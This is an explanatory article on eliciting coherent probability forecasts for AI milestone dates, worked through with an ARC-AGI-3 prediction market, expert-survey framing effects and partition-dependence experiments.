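# Eliciting coherent probability distributions over AI milestone dates

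## What makes a forecast of a date coherent?

A forecast of when an AI system will reach some milestone is a probability distribution over dates. Someone who expects an event "around 2030" could, if pressed, also give probabilities for 2027, 2040 and never. Nobody can write down a number for every day, so people who collect forecasts ask a few questions and infer the rest. They may survey experts or use prediction markets. Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens by a given date, and observers read the price of each contract as a probability.

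A forecaster's answers about dates often contradict each other. For example, a forecaster may give an event a 40% chance of happening before 2027 and a 35% chance of happening before 2028, even though anything that happens before 2027 also happens before 2028. A set of probabilities is coherent when it follows the rules of probability. Only a few rules apply to dates, and an example with one small market can introduce most of them.

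### The ARC-AGI-3 market

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle environments without instructions. An AI has to explore each one, work out the goal and reach it, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In spring 2026 leading models scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

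On Manifold, a prediction site that runs on play money, 26 traders had bet on the question *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* In June 2026, the prices for reaching 50% before each date were 15% for July 2026, 52% for January 2027, 81% for July 2027, 87% for January 2028, 88% for July 2028, and 91% for January 2029. The price for any later time was 7%. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, a price of 75% means that traders will pay up to 75 units of play money for a return of 100.

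The first six answers overlap because each includes all the earlier ones. Subtracting each price from the next gives the chance for the period between them. The event has a 52 − 15 = 37% chance of falling between July and December 2026, an 81 − 52 = 29% chance of falling in the first half of 2027, and so on. The full list of percentages is 15, 37, 29, 6, 1, 3 and 7.

Those numbers add up to 98. Rounding explains less than one point of the gap, because the unrounded prices behind 91% and 7% could add up to at most just under 99%. A better explanation is that "Any time after January 1 2029" requires a model to reach 50% eventually, so no answer pays out if none ever does. These prices would be exactly right for a trader who gave "never" a 2% chance. But traders may have read the last answer as "not before 2029", in which case the missing 2% is a small inconsistency that nobody had corrected.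 The prices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Manifold would not have closed the gap automatically, because it lets a question's creator choose between answers that must sum to 100% and answers that trade independently, and overlapping answers like these have to be independent.

GPT-6 Astra has since reached the milestone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives it a score of 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations. Buntz (2026) reported the lower score on 3 September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. That date falls in the second range, which traders had considered the most likely, at 37%.

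### Four ways to write the same forecast

The six "before" prices are points on a cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives, for each date, the probability that the event happens before it. If T is the unknown date of the event, the CDF is F(t) = P(T < t). A cumulative question, such as "what is the chance before January 2027?", asks for one point on the CDF.

The separate ranges are date bins, and exactly one will contain the outcome if the last bin covers "later or never". A bin's probability is the rise in the cumulative curve F across it, F(end) − F(start). A running total of the bin probabilities gives the curve's value at the end of each bin.

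A quantile is the date at which the curve reaches a given probability, and the median is the 50% quantile. In the ARC-AGI-3 market, the curve is at 15% on 1 July 2026 and 52% on 1 January 2027, so the median falls between those dates. If the curve rises in a straight line between them, the median is about 22 December 2026. The same method puts the 90% quantile at about 1 November 2028. Both dates depend on the straight-line assumption, which doesn't come from the traders. The 10% quantile is before 1 July 2026, but the prices don't determine it more exactly. Some quantiles may not exist. If "never" has a 2% probability, there is no date by which the event has a 99% chance of having happened.

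The last form is the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. To get it, divide a bin by the probability still left at its start:

hazard = (F(end) − F(start)) / (1 − F(start))

For the second half of 2026, the hazard is 37 / 85, or 44%. Multiplying the chances of getting through each period without the event gives the chance that it still hasn't happened, and subtracting that from 1 gives the original curve. The first three hazards below give 0.85 × 0.56 × 0.40, or about a 19% chance that the event hasn't happened by July 2027, which matches the price of 81%.

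| Period | CDF at the end | Bin | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of June 2026 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| July–December 2026 | 52% | 37% | 44% |
| January–June 2027 | 81% | 29% | 60% |
| July–December 2027 | 87% | 6% | 32% |
| January–June 2028 | 88% | 1% | 8% |
| July–December 2028 | 91% | 3% | 25% |
| 2029 or later | – | 7% | – |

The four forms carry the same information, but some features are much easier to see in one than in another. The cumulative prices 87, 88, 91 look like a curve flattening out, while the hazard column shows the chance dropping to 8% in the first half of 2028 and then tripling. That dip is hard to explain, and allowing for rounding does not quite remove it. It is still coherent, because a cumulative curve can have any number of odd bumps as long as it never goes down.

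### The conditions

Coherent cumulative probabilities never fall as the date moves later. On a market where each answer is priced independently, traders have to keep the probabilities in order themselves. A Manifold user complained in 2024 that when a date question has too few bets, "before 2026" can end up with a higher probability than "before 2027", and asked for a format that would prevent this.

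Probabilities assigned to bins are coherent if none is negative and they sum to one. The sum rule applies only if the bins cover every outcome, including the one people most easily forget, that the event never happens. "Never" can have its own bin or share one with "later". Once it is included, a total below one is a contradiction. Manifold's *When will Epoch's Frontier Math be solved?*, a 2025 question about a hard mathematics benchmark, offered the single years from 2025 to 2028 plus "Later/Never". Exactly one of the five answers had to be correct, yet at one point their prices added up to 75%. One trader objected that the site had started each answer at 50%, when five exclusive answers should each start at 20%.

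Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) state the same conditions for events of any kind in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a paper on forecasts by language models. If one event implies another, the first cannot be more probable than the second. They call this nesting, and the CDF condition is a case of it. The probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes must sum to one, which is the condition on bins. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must also sum to one, so a forecaster who gives a 91% chance of success before January 2029 must give a 9% chance of no success by then.

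Quantiles must also stay in order, so the 90% date cannot come before the 50% date. Hazard rates, by contrast, hardly constrain each other. Any list of numbers between 0 and 1 describes a valid curve, so a person who answers only in hazard rates cannot contradict themselves, though the resulting curve may surprise them.

Coherence also constrains how a forecast changes over time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence for models that learn from new data as agreement between the current prediction and the average prediction expected after updating. In June, the ARC-AGI-3 prices implied a 52% chance of success before January 2027, and a 15% chance of success in June itself. If a trader learned on 1 July that June had brought success, their forecast would rise to 100%. If June had brought no success, and they learned nothing else,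 their forecast should fall to the hazard rate of 44%. Weighting 100% by 0.15 and 44% by 0.85 gives the original 52% (with the unrounded hazard). A trader who expected to stay at 52% after a June without success would therefore have an incoherent forecast.

### Why incoherent odds allow a guaranteed profit

People usually justify these rules by supposing that forecasters must take either side of a bet at their own odds. A forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance must then buy or sell, for 40 cents, a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. The forecaster who gave 40% for "before 2027" and 35% for "before 2028" would have to buy the first contract from an opponent for 40 cents and sell them the second for 35. This puts the opponent 5 cents ahead, and they keep at least that much whatever happens. If the event happens before 2027, both contracts pay a dollar and the payments cancel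 out. If it happens during 2027, only the opponent's contract pays. If it happens later or never, neither contract pays.

A set of bets like this is a Dutch book. Probabilities that sum to the wrong total also permit one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a person with 51% confidence in a statement and 51% in its denial pays $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1.

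The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on this theorem and measures a forecaster's incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. In one of its examples, a language model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for a stock's return landing in two adjacent ranges, and 0.8167 for the two ranges combined, though the parts add up to only 0.7833. Someone who splits one unit of stake equally over three bets, buying the two parts and selling the whole, gains about 0.011 whatever the stock does. The smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent is also about 0.011, added to each part and subtracted from the whole.

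By this measure the 2% gap in the ARC-AGI-3 market is tiny. If the last answer included "never", raising 91% and 7% by one point each would repair it, and the guaranteed profit would be one unit per hundred staked. Trading costs can cancel a profit that small. Cotton (2026), in *Non-Convex Market Makers*, proves that a proportional fee at least as large as the incoherence per unit traded eliminates the sure profit. If "never" was a separate possibility, there was no sure profit, because both contracts would lose if no model ever reached 50%.

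Philosophers disagree about how much a Dutch book proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's longer entry under the same title notes that an incoherent person can decline to bet, and that an opponent who took the opposite side of every bet would give them a guaranteed gain. The argument is therefore weak as a prediction that incoherent people will lose money, but much stronger as a test of whether a set of probabilities contradicts itself. Survey respondents, who place no bets, can fail that test without losing money.

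### Whose contradiction is it?

A person who gives a 40% chance of reaching a milestone by one date and 35% by a later date is contradicting themselves, and pointing this out will usually get them to change a number.

A survey can produce conflicting forecasts even when every respondent is coherent. Suppose it asks half of its experts for the probability that an event happens within given numbers of years (the fixed-years framing) and the other half for the years by which the event reaches given probabilities (the fixed-probabilities framing). The two halves may imply quite different curves. If the survey assigned experts to the two framings at random, a gap too large for chance must come from the wording, and at least one of the curves is a poor guide to what the experts as a group believe.

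Separate markets have separate traders, so they can price the same contract differently even if each trader is consistent. The difference makes a Dutch book possible, because anyone with access to both markets can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. This holds only if the contracts are the same, which similar titles don't guarantee. Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* used the same threshold and official leaderboard as the date question, but its creator leaned towards excluding scaffolds (extra software that third parties build around an existing model). The date question stated no such exclusion. If a scaffolded system had been the first to pass 50% on the leaderboard, one question could have been settled months before the other, so a trader could reasonably have held different expectations about the two dates.

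A stricter milestone should have a lower probability than a looser one. Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* stood at 16%, against 52% for reaching a score of 50% before January 2027. A model that matches the human baseline has also passed 50%, so these forecasts are consistent, but they would contradict each other if the first probability were higher than the second.

The terms of a question can also change while it is open. In April 2026 ARC Prize began comparing AI systems with the median human player on each level instead of the second-best, and raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%. The creator of the date question adopted the new scale because outsiders could not compute scores on the old one. A price from before the change and a price from June therefore refer to slightly different events.

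### Coherent forecasts can be wrong

None of these conditions depends on what actually happens. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Reason and colleagues likewise write that repairing a model's predictions "removes inconsistency, not inaccuracy". When numbers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but whether making them agree brings them closer to the truth is an empirical question.

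The outcome was reasonably consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 prices. Linear interpolation between the July and January prices implies that traders in June gave the event about a 28% chance of happening by 3 September, so it happened earlier than their median date but well within the range they considered plausible. A forecast that put 1% on 2026 and 99% on "2029, later or never" would have been just as coherent but badly wrong.

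## Do people give the same forecast when asked for probabilities and when asked for years?

A coherent forecaster gives points on the same CDF whether a survey asks for probabilities (the fixed-years framing) or for years (the fixed-probabilities framing). But groups of AI researchers who were given different framings have often given different CDFs.

Most of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023 among people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Its best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

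### Two questions about one curve

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe both ways of asking in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The fixed-years framing asked how likely it was that a task would be feasible for AI within the next 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the longest horizon was 40 years instead of 50, a mistake from an earlier survey that the organisers kept so that results stayed comparable. The fixed-probabilities framing asked for the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, worded as "a small chance", "an even chance" and "a high chance".

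Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reused the 2016 HLMI question in their own survey and printed the wording in *Forecasting AI Progress*. One version read "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years? 20 years? 40 years?" The other began "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?" and then repeated the question for 50% and 90%.

Suppose a respondent thinks that HLMI has a 3% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already. With this constant hazard rate, the probability that HLMI arrives within t years is F(t) = 1 − 0.97^t. Under the fixed-years framing, the respondent should answer 26%, 46% and 70% for 10, 20 and 40 years. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, they should answer about 3.5, 23 and 76 years for 10%, 50% and 90%. All six answers lie on the same curve, even though the two sets of numbers look unrelated.

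The two sets of answers cover different parts of this respondent's probability distribution. The fixed-years answers leave out the first decade, where the 10% date falls, and everything after year 40, where the 90% date falls. To compare the framings, researchers usually fit a smooth curve through each person's three points, and a poor fit could make the results differ between framings even if everyone's answers were coherent.

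Comparing group medians shows whether the two kinds of forecast agree, without any curve fitting. If half of a group put their 50% date at 40 years or sooner, half of the group must give HLMI at least a 50% chance within 40 years. A second group with the same beliefs, asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, should therefore give a median of at least 50%. The same reasoning works for 10% and 90% dates, but not for averages, which a few extreme answers can dominate.

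### How ESPAI compared the framings

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts emailed people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent to one of the two framings with equal probability, and used the same framing throughout to minimise confusion. No respondent saw every question. The HLMI comparison includes 875 people in the fixed-probabilities group and 837 in the fixed-years group, while each of 39 narrower tasks received around 250 estimates in total.

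Random assignment divides optimists and pessimists roughly evenly between the two groups. With more than 800 people in each, chance differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain a twofold gap.

ESPAI showed each respondent only one framing, so no one could contradict themselves across framings. It did screen for contradictions within each person's answers, and discarded those in which the probability fell as the date moved later. This removed 555 of 17,793 answers (3%). Nearly all respondents can pass this check even if the two framings produce incompatible forecasts.

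### The gap for HLMI

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, of 352 machine learning researchers in 2016, and found framing effects in all its prediction questions and in pilot studies. In a regression on each respondent's median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), controlling for region, gender, seniority and citations, the fixed-probabilities framing, which gives probabilities and asks for years, was associated with dates about 29% closer (95% interval roughly 1% to 49%). The difference by region was larger, with respondents who had undergraduate degrees from North America giving dates nearly three times as far away as those with degrees from Asia.

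In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, asking about fixed years again produced later forecasts than asking about fixed probabilities. For 2022, Grace and colleagues give only the combined median, 37 years. The 2023 medians were 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 with fixed years. Both are below the 2022 figure, so the shift towards earlier dates is visible with either framing. The 2023 forecasts were made in October of that year, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so they are better evidence about how people answer questions than about when HLMI will arrive.

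Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019 among 289 researchers who had not taken part before. Their milestone was slightly easier, since it required machines to beat the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks. The fixed-probabilities framing shortened the median time to the milestone by about 43%. The paper gives 57%, but that treats a coefficient of −0.570 on the logarithm of years as a percentage change. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing this regression to add that none of its significant results would remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

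The estimates of 29% and 43% come from regressions on individual answers, while the 2023 estimate of 50% is a ratio between the medians of two combined curves, so the three figures don't show that the effect is growing.

Zhang and colleagues also went back to everyone who had taken the 2016 survey. They could match 49 people who answered the original HLMI question in both years under the same framing. The median answers were:

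| Framing | Question | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities (27 people) | Years until 10% | 17 | 20 |
| | Years until 50% | 47 | 40 |
| | Years until 90% | 97 | 100 |
| Fixed years (22 people) | Probability within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| | Probability within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| | Probability within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

In 2019, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance at 40 years, while the fixed-years group gave a 10% chance by then. This comparison uses no curve fitting, so the fitting method can't explain the difference. However, the groups are small, and only about a quarter of the 2016 respondents replied, so those who did may not be typical of the groups they came from.

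In 2016 the two groups nearly agreed about the near future, with one giving a 10% chance within 17 years and the other within 20. They differed on how fast the probability would rise after that. A single curve that fit both groups' answers would have to rise from 22% at 40 years to 50% at 47 years.

Framing also affected whether opinion seemed to have changed. Between 2016 and 2019 the fixed-years group became more sceptical, a statistically significant shift (p = 0.03), while the fixed-probabilities group showed no detectable change (p = 0.86). Anyone comparing surveys over time therefore needs to use the same framing. Grace and colleagues did this when testing whether expectations changed between 2022 and 2023. Among fixed-probabilities respondents alone, the average 50% date for HLMI came about 12 years closer, after trimming extreme answers.

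### The gap for narrower tasks

ESPAI also asks about specific tasks, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant can, or composing a song good enough for the US Top 40. Zhang and colleagues published the 2016 medians for 20 of these tasks, with between 10 and 29 people per task in each framing. These samples are too small to say much about any one task, but there is a pattern across all 20.

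For nine tasks, the fixed-probabilities group's 50% date fell exactly on one of the horizons shown to the fixed-years group (10, 20 or 50 years). If the two framings produced the same forecasts, the fixed-years group would have given at least 50% for that horizon. Its answers ranged from 20% to 70% across the nine tasks, with a median of 50%, so the framings agreed on the whole.

The two groups disagreed about 90% dates. The fixed-probabilities group's 90% date again fell on a listed horizon for nine tasks, though not all the same ones. To be consistent with those dates, the fixed-years group should have given at least 90% for each task, but it did so only for transcribing speech, and its typical answer was 55%. For telephone banking, the fixed-probabilities group gave AI a 90% chance of matching human operators within 10 years, while the fixed-years group gave it 40%.

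For narrow tasks in 2016, forecasts from the two framings differed mainly in how long success might take if progress was slow. This matters for anyone who reads the 90% date as a cautious upper estimate, because a planner who accepted "90% within 10 years" would be far more confident than the researchers who were asked for probabilities.

### A newer survey without a clear gap

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, using both the probability framing and the year framing. Under their definition, a system has subjective experience if it can perceive, feel or otherwise experience things from one point of view. After fitting a distribution to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the median dates under the two framings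 (p = 0.88).

The medians of the raw answers are less reassuring:

| Framing | Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Probability already in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| | Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| | Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Fixed probabilities | Year of 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| | Year of 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| | Year of 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

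Researchers asked for years gave 2100 as the date by which the chance reached 90%, while those asked for probabilities gave only a 70% chance by 2100. The gap was larger in the public sample, where one half reached 90% by 2075 and the other half reached no more than 60% by 2100. As with the 2016 tasks, the answers differ most clearly at high probabilities, so a test comparing median dates is unlikely to detect the difference.

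All the figures in the table are respondents' own forecasts. The survey also asked people to guess what others would say, and these guesses tended to be earlier than the actual medians, except that researchers and the public both guessed their own group's dates accurately under the fixed-probabilities framing. These results measure how well people know each other's opinions, and a wrong guess doesn't make a person's own forecast incoherent.

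### Why the answers differ

One possible reason for the difference is that the fixed-probabilities question assumes the event will eventually reach each probability it asks about. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that the event never happens can't give a date by which it is 90% likely. Dreksler and colleagues didn't let respondents choose "never" under this framing, and they warn that this may have made the dates too early. Many respondents would have needed the option. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience, and the median researcher gave 10%.

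ESPAI was less strict because it let people type their own answers. Some wrote "never" or "infinity", which the 2023 analysis recorded as 100 million years. But respondents had to think of that answer themselves, while people in the fixed-years group could express the same doubt by giving a low probability.

This explanation suits subjective experience and perhaps HLMI, but not laundry folding. In 2016 the fixed-years group gave a 55% chance that within 10 years AI would fold laundry well, and a 99% chance that it would within 50, so almost nobody doubted that it would happen eventually. Yet the fixed-probabilities group said the chance would reach 90% in 10 years.

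A likelier cause for tasks like this is that people state ranges that are too narrow. Psychology studies have repeatedly found that when people give a range they are 80% sure contains some quantity, the true value usually falls outside it more than 20% of the time. The 10% and 90% dates form an 80% range, which for laundry ran from 2 years to 10. If respondents start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it, their 90% date will be too early even if their 50% date is reasonable. That fits the 2016 tasks, where the middle dates roughly agreed and the late ones didn't, but not the recontacted HLMI respondents, who gave wide ranges and disagreed most clearly at the 50% date.

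The fixed-years framing could have its own bias, because people who are unsure may drift towards the middle of a probability scale and answer 70% or 55% when they believe 90%. This may contribute to the gap for likely events, but it can't account for the HLMI results. A pull to the middle should also make low probabilities too high, yet the recontacted researchers gave only 1%, 4% and 10% for HLMI in 2019. The 2016 question about writing a bestselling book doesn't fit this explanation either. The fixed-probabilities group put a 10% chance at 10 years, while the fixed-years group gave 1% for the same period.

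The years on the list may matter as well. A question that mentions 10, 20 and 50 years may suggest that the event belongs somewhere in the coming decades, and one that mentions 1, 5 and 10 may suggest that it is close. Zhang and colleagues happened to make this change. For narrow tasks, their 2019 survey listed 1, 5 and 10 years where the 2016 survey had listed 10, 20 and 50. "Within 10 years" went from being the shortest option to being the longest, while the fixed-probabilities question kept the same three probabilities. Five tasks show what happened most clearly:

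| Task | Years until 50%, 2016 | Years until 50%, 2019 | Probability within 10 years, 2016 | Probability within 10 years, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 10 | 55% | 80% |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects | 4.5 | 5 | 50% | 98% |
| Recognise an object after one example | 8 | 10 | 25% | 60% |
| Work out a virtual world's equations | 10 | 12.5 | 20% | 40% |
| Write a history essay | 7 | 10 | 25% | 85% |

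Respondents who gave years thought these tasks were slightly further off in 2019 than in 2016, while those who gave probabilities thought success within 10 years had become much more likely. A real change of opinion should have moved both groups in the same direction. The essay result is especially informative because its probability more than tripled even though the 2019 version was harder (ten pages for a college class, rather than an essay for high school). For most other tasks, both groups' forecasts moved earlier, so those results don't distinguish a change of opinion from an effect of the changed list.

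In 2019, the usual framing effect was also reversed for several tasks. The fixed-probabilities group gave the essay task a 50% chance within 10 years, while the fixed-years group gave it 85%. Asking for probabilities has led people to give later dates for HLMI, where the listed horizons were distant, but listing nearer horizons seems able to reverse the effect.

This is only a rough test, because respondents were not randomly assigned to the two lists, the samples were small and contained different people, and the definition of success changed from "feasible" in 2016 to "achieved and made public" in 2019. The new definition can't explain the reversal within 2019, since both framings used it. Respondents also paid some attention to the actual numbers of years. When the list began at 1 year, most of their median probabilities for that year were 10% or lower.

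Of these explanations, only the listed horizons can explain a reversal. Narrow ranges and the missing "never" help explain why 90% dates are so early. None of these explanations has been properly tested in experiments on AI questions, and more than one could affect the same answer.

### Which framing should one believe?

Random assignment shows that the wording changed the answers, but not which answers it distorted. Suppose the researchers in the 2023 survey all privately believed that HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years. The fixed-years question would then have doubled their forecast. If their private forecast was 34 years, the fixed-probabilities question would have halved it. If it was 25 years, the fixed-years question would have lengthened it and the fixed-probabilities question would have shortened it. All three cases would produce the same data.

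Most respondents may also have had no settled belief for a question to distort. Only 7.6% of those asked in 2023 had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive. Someone who first works out a date during a survey, with four or five other topics to get through, may well base the answer on whatever the question supplies.

Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that earlier forecasting research had documented differences between the framings. Psychologists tended to use fixed years, while recent surveys about HLMI had used fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which was more accurate, so they averaged the two. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues also wrote that they did not know which framing was more accurate, and they gave both equal weight. Its headline forecast of a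 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 comes from that average.

Weighting the two framings equally is a sensible hedge when there is no reason to prefer either. The errors would cancel if the two questions biased answers in opposite directions by similar amounts. If only one question biases answers, though, the average keeps half of that bias. The published confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it measures how much the result might vary with a different sample of researchers. More respondents would narrow the interval but wouldn't close the gap between the framings.

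Asking the same people both questions would help show what they believe. A researcher who answered both "50% by year 17" and "25% by year 17" could be shown the conflict and asked which number to change. If most people changed the answer they gave under the same framing, that would be decent evidence that the other framing fits their considered view better. ESPAI can't provide this evidence because it gave each person only one framing.

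Only outcomes can show whether a framing gives accurate forecasts. Zhang and colleagues counted two of the 2016 tasks as achieved by the start of 2022. The first was winning at poker, which they credited to the program Pluribus in July 2019, about three years after the survey. The fixed-probabilities group had put its 50% date at exactly three years. The fixed-years group had given a 70% chance of success within 10 years, which is compatible with success in year three but doesn't point to that year in particular.

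The second was beating professional testers at all Atari games, which a DeepMind system achieved in March 2020. In 2016 both framings implied a 50% chance within 10 years, and it took less than four. The 2019 survey repeated the question about half a year before the result. This time the fixed-years group came slightly closer, giving a 10% chance within one year and 80% within five. The fixed-probabilities group gave a 10% chance within two years and 50% within four. Each framing did better once, so these two cases don't show which one to prefer.

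## Do the listed dates and date ranges change the answer?

In experiments, people's probabilities have shifted depending on which dates and date ranges they were shown. For a coherent forecaster, the deadline in a cumulative question or the boundaries between date bins would only determine which points on the CDF the answers reveal.

When people divide probability among N bins, the share they give each bin shifts towards 1/N, as Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) explain in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Splitting a bin in two raises the total probability people give it, and merging two bins lowers their combined probability.

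### How splitting a bin adds probability

A forecaster might believe there is a 30% chance that an AI milestone arrives after 2040 or never, and a survey might offer four date bins, including "after 2040 or never." If the forecaster's answer gives half the weight to this belief and half to an equal split of 25% per bin, the answer for that bin is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 25% = 27.5%.

A second survey divides that bin into three ("2041–2050", "2051–2070" and "after 2070 or never") and leaves the others unchanged. There are now six bins, so an equal split puts 3/6 = 50% on everything after 2040. The forecaster's total for the three late bins rises to 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 40%, although their belief hasn't changed.

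| Dates | Belief | Answer with four bins | Answer with six bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 20% | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| 2030–2034 | 30% | 27.5% | 23.3% |
| 2035–2040 | 20% | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| After 2040 or never | 30% | 27.5% | 40.0% |

In general, if a range of dates takes up k of the N bins, and the equal split has weight w,

answer = w × k/N + (1 − w) × belief

Splitting the last bin into three raises k/N for that period from 1/4 to 3/6. This adds 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 percentage points to the period's probability, whatever the forecaster believes, and takes the same total from the earlier bins. Assuming a straight line between the points, the median moves from the end of 2034 to about September 2037 entirely because of the form's layout.

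Both sets of answers sum to 100%, apart from rounding, so each is coherent by itself. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the two surveys.

An equal split can be a reasonable starting point, as when someone who knows nothing about ten candidates gives each a 1/10 chance of winning. But the number of categories may depend only on how the designer laid out the form. Respondents might also take the bins as a hint, assuming that an informed designer wouldn't list three periods after 2040 unless all three were serious possibilities. That would be a sensible inference, though the designer may not have meant to give a hint.

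Colin Camerer, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, has another explanation. He thinks that a specific scenario is easier to picture, and said in Caltech's announcement of the results, "Whatever we're thinking about, seems more likely." In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) propose that people judge a probability by imagining possible outcomes one after another and noting what share of them fit. Someone who imagines only a few outcomes relies more on a starting assumption that all the bins are equally likely, so the effect would be strongest where people have thought least about the question.

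### Wording that only hints at the categories

In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested whether a question could produce this effect without listing any categories. They asked one group for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, so an equal split gives 1/2. They asked another group for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. This wording suggests seven possibilities, so an equal split gives 1/7.

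In their first study, they asked 94 people three questions of this kind. With the which-one wording, 49% of answers matched an equal split across all the possibilities, compared with 19% with the either/or wording.

Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether the which-one wording lowers answers in general by asking 42 people how likely the warmest day was to fall on a weekday. Counting days gives 5/7 here, which is more than 1/2, so partition dependence predicts higher answers with the which-one wording. As predicted, the mean was higher with that wording, at 72% against 61%.

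Another study tested people who had some relevant information. Among 73 people who had read part of a recommendation letter, the median probability that the applicant would get a job was 40% with the either/or wording and 23% with the which-one wording. A further study measured choices instead of stated probabilities. In it, 144 people chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if a particular share rose more than any other in the Dow Jones index. 23% chose the bet with the either/or wording and 11% with the which-one wording, a difference that only just passed a one-tailed significance test.

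In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated these four studies with 603 Americans. They registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned each person to one of the two wordings. The first five rows below show mean probabilities, and the last shows the share of people who took the bet.

| Question | Either/or wording | Which-one wording | Did the effect replicate? |
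|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday will be the hottest day | 31.9% | 26.7% | Yes |
| Michigan will win a lacrosse title | 27.7% | 25.1% | In one of two tests |
| IBM will be the Dow's best share | 19.8% | 18.0% | No |
| The warmest day will be a weekday | 56.8% | 66.9% | Yes |
| The applicant will get the job | 59.9% | 47.5% | Yes |
| Chose the IBM bet over $10 | 21.0% | 23.8% | No |

Ding and Feldman called this a mostly successful replication because three of the four studies found the effect. That count is slightly generous. They included the first study because two of its three questions showed the effect, a rule they adopted after seeing the results, and one of those two was the lacrosse question. The effects were also smaller than in 2003. The choice study did not replicate the effect, as its difference was in the wrong direction and well within chance.

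A hint in the wording has less influence when people can easily see the categories without it. About 41% of people gave IBM a probability close to 1/30 under both wordings, and many of them seem to have counted the 30 shares in the index for themselves. In the Sunday question, a third of those who read the either/or wording still answered close to 1/7.

Participants in the replication also gave the probability that each event would *not* happen. On average, the two probabilities added up to about 100% for every question except the IBM one, where the which-one group's answers added up to 93.5%. So people can give consistent probabilities for an event and its opposite and still be influenced by the number of categories they have in mind.

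By the formula above, the differences in mean probability correspond to weights of 4% (IBM) to 47% (the weekday question) on the equal split. A survey with date bins shows respondents its categories instead of only implying them, so experiments that used explicit ranges are a closer comparison.

### Traders given different ranges

Sonnemann and colleagues looked for partition dependence in four sets of market data, two from their own experiments and two from existing markets. A Journalist's Resource summary with the same title as the paper gives most of the figures.

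In the laboratory, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sports and weather outcomes. The researchers divided each outcome's range into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one trading group and the two highest for the other, so a range covered by one contract in one group was split between two in the other. For the temperature in Münster, one group priced "20 to 23.9°C" at 35.4% and "above 24°C" at 49.6%, a total of 85%. The other group priced "above 20°C" at 70.7%. On average, splitting a range raised its total price by 27 percentage points for financial outcomes, 23 for sports and 15 for weather.

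If every trader had split probability equally, the difference would have been 33 points (two contracts out of three against one out of three). The observed differences imply weights on the equal split of about 80% for finance, 69% for sports and 45% for weather. This conversion is rough because it treats a market price as one person's answer, but it suggests that the half-and-half forecaster in the example is fairly realistic. The effect was smallest for local weather, which the traders probably knew most about.

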